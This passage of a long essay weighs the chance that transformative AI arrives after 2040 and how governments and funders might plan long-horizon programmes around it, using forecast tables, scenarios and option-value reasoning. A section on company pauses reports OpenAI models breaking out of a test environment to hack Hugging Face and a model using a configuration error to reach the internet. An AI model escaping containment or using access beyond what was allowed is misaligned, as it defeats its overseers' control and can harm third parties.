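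Commenters replied that financial markets weren't pricing in imminent transformation and that clever people had often made bold predictions that failed. These are reasons to think early arrival less likely, but not to leave it out of a plan. A college student gave a better answer. He put a 25% chance on AI being able to do AI research on its own by 2040, and said he was willing to give up a quarter of his impact by betting on a later date. He also wanted a plan for switching to AI safety if, for example, even conservative forecasters came to expect AGI before 2040. Ord's objection doesn't apply to this bet, because the student said how much impact he was willing to lose.

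The strongest reply in favor of planning as usual is that some plans don't depend on when transformative AI arrives. A charity that would buy the same nets for 2027 even if it knew transformative AI would arrive in 2029 doesn't need a forecast. A government building a port for garment exports probably does, since automated factories abroad could take its customers before the port has paid for itself.

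## How likely late arrival is

To decide on the port, the government needs to know the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by 2040. Published forecasts put it from under 25% to nearly 80%. Much of that gap exists because forecasters define the event differently, but they also disagree about how fast AI will improve. In November 2026 METR reported that AI had begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic, and several well-known forecasters then moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

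### What forecasters expect

Ord's forecast is the easiest to use because his threshold is close to what planners care about. It requires AI that doubles the rate of technological progress and would be capable of taking over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He therefore leaves about a one-in-ten chance that such AI takes more than a century or never arrives.

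In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts was 2030. He gave a 24% chance that it would arrive after January 2037, including at least a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since moved their forecasts earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They put the chance of reaching the broader threshold of matching top human experts before 2028 at 35–65%. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

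The November headline figures from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stop at 2027, but their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), covers later years. In it, Halstead gave an 80% chance that an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give it up, would exist by January 2035.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance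 of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050.

That date leaves out the 20% chance that arrival doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the two medians, a rough method, gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, and arrival becomes more likely than not around 2057. The question is also awkwardly worded, because panelists have to predict what other panelists will agree on. The institute had to revise an earlier report over a question of this type, as a reader of its *Introducing LEAP* noted.

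AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about an even higher threshold, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The previous year's survey had put the 50% point at 2060, according to VentureBeat. When the newer survey asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the 50% point was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. To produce these dates, analysts fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement, so the far end of such a curve deserves little weight.

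Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

| Forecast | Threshold | Median | Not by 2035 | Not by 2040 | Not by 2050 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
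| Ord, July 2026 | Could take over the world; doubles technological progress | 2038 | ~60% | ~47% | ~37% | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | ~30% | 10–24% | At least 10% | Roughly |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replaces a company's AI researchers | 2027 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Too narrow |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Replaces a company's software engineers | Before 2030 | 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | Too narrow |
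| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 | Under 50% | Under 50% | Under 50% | Too easy |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 | Under 50% | Under 50% | Under 50% | Roughly |
| Erdil, 2025 | Automates all remote work | 2045 | Over 50% | Over 50% | Under 50% | Too demanding |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | ~65% | ~58% | Under 50% | Too demanding |
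| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats professionals in every non-physical occupation | ~2057 | Over 80% | ~78% | ~60% | Too demanding |

A tilde marks a value calculated from published points. We interpolate by assuming that, between two such points, each doubling of the wait adds the same amount of probability.

The definitions marked "too demanding" overstate the chance of late arrival, because AI could double the pace of research while still doing worse than a good lawyer or costing ten times as much. The 78% is therefore best treated as an upper bound. Defining arrival as an automated coder understates the chance, since one could exist for years before industries such as shipping changed. The two closest definitions with figures for 2040 are Ord's, which gives 47%, and Kokotajlo's, which gives 10–24%.

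In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in the institute's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So a planner who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of dates.

### Why the tail is so long

Nobody knows how hard transformative AI is to build, even to within a factor of a thousand. This uncertainty matters most if progress later slows. For illustration, suppose transformative AI needs between 10 and 100,000 times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of today's systems, and each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to be the one that suffices. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years from 2026, it covers the whole range between 2028 and 2036, so there is no chance of late arrival.

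Now suppose growth slows after 2032 to tenfold every eight years. The first half of the range still takes until 2032, so the median doesn't change. But the next factor of ten takes until 2040 and the last until 2048, which puts a quarter of the probability after 2040.

There are good reasons to expect some slowing. Ord points out that part of the recent growth came from companies spending more and taking over chip-making capacity that had served other uses, which they can't do indefinitely. New factories and power stations take time to build. The supply of human writing is also limited, since each year's new books and papers add little to what AI companies already have. Even a model that mostly extrapolates past trends can produce a long tail of late arrival dates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs gave a median arrival date of 2036 but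 only a 70% chance of arrival by 2050.

More computing power may also not be enough. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a system can attempt a problem thousands of times and check each answer. Most work can't be checked this way. Ord gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one. The Romanian site Playtech reported that in an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed.

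AGI could arrive soon even if it requires new ideas. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI still lacks continuous learning, good memory and consistent reasoning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he nonetheless expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. But researchers can't schedule breakthroughs the way companies schedule data centres, so any forecast that depends on a breakthrough should have a wide range.

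Governments or companies could also hold AI back on purpose. Suppose technical obstacles alone leave a 15% chance of arrival after 2040, and there is an independent 20% chance that a treaty delays it until then. The total chance of late arrival would be 32%, more than twice the purely technical forecast. The AI Futures Project's forecasts deliberately exclude this possibility. Lifland and his colleagues are among those who expect the earliest dates, but they are also among those pushing hardest for delay, through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause of a year or two would hardly change the chance of arrival after 2040. To have a large effect, countries would have to keep the restrictions in place for most of the period.

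Finally, the forecasting model may be wrong. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for things nobody had thought of. This raised the chance of no automated coder by 2035 from just over 10% to 20%, so nearly half of that 20% comes from his doubts about the model.

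### If nothing has happened by 2032

A forecaster who sees 2032 pass without transformative AI has to remove the probability assigned to earlier dates and scale up the rest. If *S(t)* is the survival probability for year *t*, the updated value is

*S(t | no arrival by 2032) = S(t) / S(2032)*

Ord's interpolated curve gives about a 74% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2032, *S(2032)*, and about a 47% chance that it has not arrived by 2040, *S(2040)*. If it has not arrived by 2032, the chance of late arrival would therefore rise from about 47% to 64%, and his median would move from 2038 to about 2050. The median would then be eighteen years away, compared with twelve in 2026.

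The same is true for a forecaster who expects early arrival. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures implied a 37% chance that AI would not reach his threshold by January 2033. If it did not, the chance of arrival after 2050 would rise from at least 10% to at least 27%.

The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the later we should expect it, because the delay is evidence about which obstacles are real. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that current methods are enough, and thinks AI has an 85% chance of arriving by 2032 if they are enough and a 5% chance if a new idea is necessary. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, the probability that a new idea is necessary rises from 40% to 81%.

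Waiting may leave planners less certain than they are now about when transformative AI will arrive. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, it replied that it usually should. But if timelines start to look longer, the probability spreads over more years, because computing power and human labour grow more slowly in later years.

This reasoning applies when researchers tried and failed. If a treaty had instead stopped them just short of building transformative AI, it could arrive soon after the treaty collapsed, and a forecaster who applied the formula mechanically would be badly misled.

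### Evidence that the tail is shrinking

AI systems are completing longer tasks at an increasing rate. Several 2026 estimates, including the one in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), found that the time horizon METR measures was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the sixteen hours METR estimated in spring 2026 would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, by autumn 2028. However, Lifland and colleagues said in August that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond even to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

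Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated what AI would achieve. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of just over three hours before the survey closed.

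Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters expected less. The score reached 94% by September.

The least accurate forecast was in AI Impacts' newest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median forecast from over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in about 2054. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, produced with Claude, of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reported that a specialist at MIT finished independent technical checks a week later and that the proof passed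 all the main ones. The institute that awards the prize has not yet accepted the proof.

These errors are a good reason to shift the expert panel's AGI dates earlier, but not to ignore those dates, because the same forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Predicting progress on a benchmark also differs from predicting when no important benchmarks will be left. Ord objects to such evidence because nobody knows whether AI has one more layer of ability to master or ten.

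#### AI speeding up AI research

One argument for late arrival, that nobody had shown a sustained acceleration of AI research, has been much weaker since November 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and found that capabilities had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

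The size of the effect surprised many specialists. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra wrote that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, put the chance of that at about one in three, according to HeadTopics (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

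Ord made his forecast before METR's report, but his curve shows roughly how much the finding should matter. If AI everywhere permanently advanced at twice the rate he had assumed, each possible wait would be half as long, and the chance of arrival after 2040 would fall from 47% to 34%. At METR's lower estimate of 1.3 times the rate, the chance would be 42%, and at three times it would be 26%. A one-off speed-up makes a modest difference because so much of Ord's probability lies decades beyond 2040. If the speed-up kept growing, as Cotra thinks it might, very little of that probability would remain.

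### Evidence that late arrival is still plausible

Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he also noted AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. The estimate covers one company and about a year. It also depends on unreleased models, since the public ones alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress.

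Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completed reliably in real work were far shorter than those in METR's tests. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would have predicted.

This is probably the best current evidence that arrival could be late, because real work includes the unclear instructions and missing context that benchmarks leave out. But it covers only a few months. Progress could also be speeding up at Anthropic while OpenAI gains slowly on messy tasks, if AI mainly speeds up the kinds of progress that companies can measure.

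Metaculus offers weaker support for late arrival. Its forecast date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, even as systems kept improving. But forecasters may have been reacting to the detailed resolution criteria of an old question, and the July forecast predates the autumn's results in mathematics.

Even some people alarmed by the November news take seriously the possibility that transformative AI will take longer to arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and said that a plan which fails if the crucial events take longer "is not a good plan".

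A roughly 20–40% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2040 seems defensible for planning. The upper end is close to Ord's forecast with a small speed-up. The lower end allows for a much faster technical path and some chance of a deliberate slowdown. This range is a judgement, and the compounding argument would justify a lower one for anyone who finds it convincing.

### How much each view needs the tail

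Concentrating on early arrival can make sense even if late arrival is fairly likely, provided that work on the early case does enough good per dollar if that case occurs. With a 20% chance of early arrival and a 40% chance of late arrival, it must do at least twice as much good per dollar as work on the late case would do if arrival is late. If the probabilities are 50% and 20%, it could do less than half as much and still be the better choice.

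A funder with a spread portfolio adjusts gradually as late arrival becomes less likely. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, moving 20 percentage points of probability from late to early arrival leaves the funder still hedging, but with much less money. The late scenario's share of the budget falls from 21% to 9% when early leverage is highest, and from 57% to 35% when late leverage is highest.

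Minimax regret does not depend on how likely late arrival is, so the November forecasts would not change the 60/40 split unless the board weighted each forecast by its credibility.

Planning as usual depends most heavily on the tail, at least for programmes whose benefits stop when AI arrives. On Ord's curve, the earlier programme that pays out in years 10, 20 and 40 keeps about 41% of its naive value, so it has to be 2.4 times as good per dollar as a fast programme. If progress is twice as fast as Ord assumed, the programme keeps 27% and has to be 3.7 times as good. The tail matters much less if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, change after arrival is slow.

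### What to watch before 2030

The AI Futures Project named a specific year, 2027, which allows the clearest test. A superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 would remove much of the probability of late arrival, although slow experiments or a treaty could still delay wider effects. If 2028 ends without such a researcher and nobody has slowed development, the case that AI still needs new ideas becomes stronger. Zvi said that outcome would surprise but not shock him.

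Repeated measurements of the pace of research would be more useful than another benchmark record. If METR finds in 2027 that research is moving at four times its old pace, the gains are probably compounding. If the pace is still about twice the old one, or falls back as companies run out of tasks with checkable answers, Ord's curve with a modest speed-up is the better guide. Either result would be more convincing if other companies gave the same access and published more of the evidence.

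Planners should also check whether the real tasks AI systems do inside AI companies begin to catch up in length with the tasks they do on benchmarks. If the gap closes, the best current evidence for late arrival disappears. A system that learned a job over several months, as a new employee does, would also be evidence against late arrival, because it would have one of the abilities Hassabis says are missing.

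Several developments would make late arrival more likely. Investors could stop paying for ever larger data centres, or chip and power supplies could fall behind demand. The United States and China could also agree on limits that inspectors can verify. Such an agreement would not show that AI is any harder to build, so a government relying on it should also plan for it to fail.

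## What a world with late arrival would look like

Transformative AI could arrive after 2040 because a treaty slows its development, because the technology turns out to be very hard to build, or because a war wrecks the chip industry. Each cause would leave governments with different needs and different amounts of money. A railway might be as valuable as its planners hoped in one of these worlds and much less valuable in another, so a funder who hedges against late arrival needs some idea of what would cause it.

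Most published scenarios stop around 2030, which is too soon to show a late world. Ord has sketched 2035, which isn't late as defined here, but every world with late arrival has to pass through it. By then the companies that lead AI today may have failed after a bubble burst. China may make its own advanced chips, because its industry will have had thirteen years under American export controls to learn how. It may also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest chip supplier. Increasingly capable AI could have pushed unemployment above 10% and made voters willing to accept rules that no government would propose today. People who warned about AI in the 2020s may find that nobody listens to them any more.

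Ord offers these as possibilities, and they need not all occur in the same world. Which ones are more likely depends on what delayed AI.

### If the technology proves hard

Companies might keep trying to build transformative AI and fall short, either because of the obstacles that Ord and Hassabis point to or because investors lose patience. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), compares such a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Air travel went on growing for decades after planes stopped getting faster, and in the OECD's stall firms likewise keep finding uses for the AI they already have.

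Some of these scenarios already look wrong. The OECD's stall assumed that in 2030 AI would manage software tasks that take a person about four hours, but METR's estimate is already sixteen hours. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, placed a plateau in late 2026, just when METR was reporting a speed-up at Anthropic. These misses are evidence against a plateau now, but much weaker evidence against one in 2032. A plateau then would leave AI more capable than either scenario assumed, but could have similar economic effects.

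Late arrival would probably affect investors first. In "A Bright Winter", an ending written by Özcan and colleagues, a leading company trains a model with five times as much computing power as any public one and gets only a modest improvement. AI shares crash and start-ups fold, but people keep using their coding assistants, doctors adopt AI for diagnosis, and investors begin to return the following year. "Slow Burn", one of five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has a similar crash in 2028. Credit and business investment shrink, which slows British growth without causing a recession, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. If organisations still struggle to adapt after that, AI's economic legacy could be as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s.

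If AI added half a percentage point to growth every year from 2026 to 2050, the economy would end up about 13% larger than it would otherwise have been. That would help a government pay for hospitals and schools, but people would still need them, and a government that had counted on AI to cover its pension promises would have less money than it expected. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares might also have less to give. Budgets would therefore be tighter than AI optimists expect, while the need for long-horizon programmes would be close to what planners assume when they ignore AI.

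A breakthrough could still come as a surprise. The Government Office for Science expects that a slowdown would send developers looking for fundamentally new kinds of AI, and one of these might suddenly work after institutions had stopped paying attention. Institutions would be more likely to stop paying attention if earlier warnings had lost their credibility, as Ord fears. Forethought is more hopeful about a breakthrough in 2045, because safety researchers would have had two more decades to understand the problem, and governments and companies would be used to working with AI. Much depends on whether safety research keeps its funding through the years when it seems unnecessary.

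### If people slow it down or stop it

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, but policymakers could not agree on a response.

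Two companies have also held back some of their own work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Smaller-scale training continued, but the largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training them on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

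UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model because Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay did not follow an incident, and smaller research projects continue. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

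| Company | What it held back | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Continues until at least January |

These pauses will probably delay transformative AI by weeks, or a few months at most. Based on METR's estimate of the speed-up, Anthropic has gained roughly an extra year of progress since October 2025, or about four months at the low end of METR's range. A six-week delay to one stage of one model offsets only part of that gain. Moving arrival from the end of 2030 to the end of 2040 would take 87 such delays in a row at every company near the frontier.

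A steady slowdown would also have to be severe. If transformative AI is four years away at today's pace, governments would have to cut the average pace by about 71% over the next fourteen years to delay it until then.

Few current proposals go that far. Amodei's November essay lists five principles for US legislation, including mandatory testing and a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's leaders suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which might not slow anyone down until transformative AI already existed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi reads Amodei as believing that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence.

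AI companies also face financial pressure not to delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, and its new shareholders presumably expect it to keep building. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A delay of decades would need something like the agreement that the Centre for Future Generations defines in its notes on method. No such agreement exists. It would bind at least twenty countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to either ban AI above a certain threshold or leave it to designated international companies.

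The United States could probably slow down on its own for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. But this argument only supports a slowdown of months or a few years. If American companies stopped for twenty years, a rival about a year behind would have ample time to pass them, even at a much slower pace.

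#### Life under a long halt

If countries agreed to a long halt, its effect on growth would depend on whether they restricted building AI or using it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue in *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a 2025 workshop with the Canadian government, that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would probably transform the world to an unprecedented degree as firms put it to use. A ban on more powerful models would leave much of that growth and its tax revenue intact, but a backlash against AI in daily life would not. In "Slow Burn", public hostility deters some use of AI in healthcare, education and criminal justice. A health ministry would then need all the nurses it had planned for, because it would get little help from AI.

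A long-horizon programme would also depend on the halt lasting, because transformative AI could arrive soon after any collapse. If limits take effect in 2030 and have a 5% chance of collapsing each year, they have a 60% chance of lasting until 2040 and a 36% chance of lasting until 2050. With a 2% annual chance of collapse, the figures are 82% and 67%.

A port that needs until 2050 to repay its cost would depend on the treaty lasting that long. A vaccination programme that protects a new group of children every year would be much safer, since most of the benefits it had already produced would remain if the treaty failed.

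### If war or financial collapse interrupts it

The Centre for Future Generations warns that a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan could cause a global economic crisis and severely slow the growth of computing power. In the Government Office for Science's "Open Frontier" scenario, conflict disrupts chip supplies and AI progress slows after 2028, but AI still displaces many workers and criminals exploit freely available models. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a complete stall unlikely on current trends, but suggest a global cyber disaster or another global catastrophe could cause one.

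A financial crash alone would probably delay arrival by a few years, because investors return fairly quickly in both sets of scenarios and useful products keep earning money in the meantime. A war over Taiwan could do more lasting damage, but it would also give the United States and China strong military reasons to build new chip factories, and the Centre for Future Generations thinks it could make an AI arms race between them more likely. To delay transformative AI beyond 2040, an interruption would have to be extremely destructive, keep recurring, or come when the technology was proving hard anyway.

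This cause would be the worst for public budgets. Suppose a government raises 40% of national income in tax and spends 8% on long-horizon programmes. A crisis cuts revenue to 36%, and defence spending rises by 2% of national income. If the government can't borrow and won't cut pensions, hospitals or other current services, it has only 2% left for the long-horizon programmes, a cut of three-quarters. The need for them may also have grown, because there is damage to repair.

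A hedge against this kind of late world should therefore favour investments that keep their value through a gap in funding. A sea wall works for years with little maintenance, and children who have learned to read don't forget how when the education budget falls. By contrast, a half-built railway is worth very little if the money stops, and a research institute that can't pay its staff may lose twenty years of work within a year.

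Waiting longer also makes an interruption more likely. Forethought suggests that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics and war between great powers, because AI could help attackers before it helps stop them. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one between 2026 and 2050 is about 21%.

Technical difficulty is the only cause that could delay transformative AI for decades without a lasting treaty or a prolonged war. It is probably the best single assumption when planning for late arrival, though crashes and regulation could easily add years to the delay. A funder can design a programme for that case, then consider how it would fare if a treaty collapsed or the programme lost its budget for five years.

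### What a late world inherits

Some of the needs of 2050 are already fairly predictable. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that people aged 65 and over will grow from about a tenth of the world's population in 2024 to about a sixth in 2050. Everyone who will be 65 or over in 2050 is already at least 40, so a change in birth rates can alter their share of the population but not their number. Unless machines can do far more of the care work by then, somebody will have to train people to look after them.

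The climate is similarly hard to change by mid-century. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimates of warming for 2041–2060 under five main scenarios ranged from 1.6°C above the 1850–1900 level, if countries cut emissions very fast, to 2.4°C, if emissions keep rising steeply. For 2081–2100, the range widens to 1.4°C to 4.4°C.

Cities will therefore need protection from heat and floods in 2050 on any of these paths. Emissions cuts, by contrast, make most of their difference after 2050, so much of their value depends on transformative AI either arriving very late or being unable to remove the carbon cheaply once it arrives.

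Infrastructure wears out regardless of how fast AI progresses. A water main that a city laid in 1970 to last eighty years will be due for replacement in 2050. AI might find the leaks sooner and plan the work better, but in the OECD's slowdown scenario robots still work mostly in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses, so people would have to dig up the street.

A child who is five in 2026 will be 29 in 2050, with perhaps forty years of work ahead. If transformative AI arrives late, these children will be the nurses, engineers and parents of that world, and a government that neglects their health or schooling now can't fully make up for it when they are adults. Their abilities may be the part of that world that planners can still influence most, because almost everything that will shape those abilities has yet to happen.

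### Decades of capable AI

Even if transformative AI arrives late, systems that fall well short of doubling the rate of technological progress can still change what a school or hospital needs. Even in the "Slow Burn" scenario, by 2030 AI writes nearly all computer code, contributes to drug discovery and handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent assistant. People remain better at open-ended work, negotiation and sensitive judgements. If progress stopped there, society would have had twenty years to adapt to such systems by 2050.

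Programmes that train people for routine office work would probably lose much of their value over that time. Training nurses or electricians looks safer, since their jobs involve physical work in unpredictable places. The jobs that disappear in "Slow Burn" are also mainly junior ones, in which people usually learn to do the senior ones. A country that still wanted experienced accountants in 2050 might therefore have to pay for several years of supervised practice that employers now provide as part of ordinary business.

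In medicine, AI could produce many more promising drugs than hospitals can test. Networks of clinics that can run trials, which take years to build, would then be more valuable than they are today. Schools might hand some teaching to AI tutors, if results like the one in Ghana hold up. They could also become more important as places to meet other people, because in "Slow Burn" many young people come to depend on AI companions and become less motivated to form human relationships.

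Capable AI could strain public budgets too. If unemployment rose from 5% to 12%, as Ord's account of 2035 allows, about 7% fewer people would be earning taxable wages. Higher profits might make up the difference, but in "Transformation Economy", another of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, they go largely to companies abroad. Higher unemployment would also leave more people available to staff care homes or build flood defences, if the government could afford to employ them.

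Planners can't know which of these changes will happen, but they can avoid fixing every detail in advance. A twenty-year plan for teacher training could commit now to the buildings and the number of trainers, and leave the curriculum open for revision every five years.

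## Which long-horizon investments can wait

A funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive has to separate the deferrable parts of a programme, which lose little if postponed, from the time-critical parts, which lose much of their value. For example, a ministry that leaves its teacher-training curriculum undecided for five years loses very little, but if it also put off hiring the trainers, hardly any new teachers would qualify in the meantime.

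### What waiting is worth

In their work on land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out in 1974 why it can be better to postpone a decision. A country that clears a forest for farming can't get the old forest back. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, when it knows more about what the forest is worth.

In an example from the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, keeping a forest for good yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later yields 140 either way. A country that waits to find out the forest's value before choosing can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. It loses that option if it clears the forest today or commits now to keeping it forever.

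Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to build it later, after seeing where prices are going. The factory may therefore be a bad investment today even if the firm expects it to earn slightly more than it costs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the forest model and the factory model have the same mathematical form. In both, the worth of keeping the choice open is

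*Option value = E[max(V − C, 0)] − max(E[V] − C, 0)*

Here *V* is what the investment turns out to yield, *C* is its cost, and *E* is the average over possible outcomes. The term before the minus sign is the value of deciding after learning *V*, and the term after it is the value of deciding now. The difference, called the option value, is never negative, because someone who learns *V* can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it. This holds even for a funder who doesn't mind risk. If waiting brings no new knowledge, the option value is zero.

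Failing to act can also be irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that a power company can't recover the cost of its pollution filters if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if warming turns out to be severe, a country can't quickly remove the greenhouse gases it has already emitted, so there is also a reason to act early. Either kind of irreversibility matters only if the future is uncertain and there is a realistic chance of wanting to undo the choice.

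### How much delay a programme can bear

Suppose a long-horizon programme costs 100 and yields 180 if transformative AI arrives late, which has a 60% chance, or 30 if it arrives early. The expected yield is 120, so starting now has an expected net value of 20.

Now suppose the government waits five years, learns whether arrival is late, and pays for the programme only if it is. If the delay does no harm, the government has a 60% chance of gaining 80, or 48 on average. The option value is therefore 28, all of it from the 40% chance of avoiding a loss of 70.

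Delay usually does some harm, though. If the programme yields only *B* when it starts five years late, waiting is better if

*0.6 × (B − 100) > 20*, so *B > 133*

The government should wait only if the delayed programme would keep at least 74% of its original benefit. Otherwise, it should start now, even though it faces a 40% chance of losing most of its investment.

In this example, option value is larger than the programme's own net value, but it may be smaller in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit other countries. A funder with a rough estimate of a programme's benefits may therefore gain more from improving that estimate than from a sophisticated calculation of the value of waiting.

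### If waiting doesn't settle the question

The calculation assumed that the government would know the answer after five years. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, the government still won't know whether it is coming in 2034 or 2064.

To see how much this matters, split the 40% chance of the bad outcome in two. In one half, AI arrives during the five-year wait, and the government cancels the programme. In the other half, AI arrives soon after the programme starts, so the government pays 100 and gets 30. After five years without AI, the chance of late arrival has risen from 60% to 75%, and the government goes ahead. If the delay does no harm, the average net value of waiting is

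*0.6 × 180 + 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 100 = 34*

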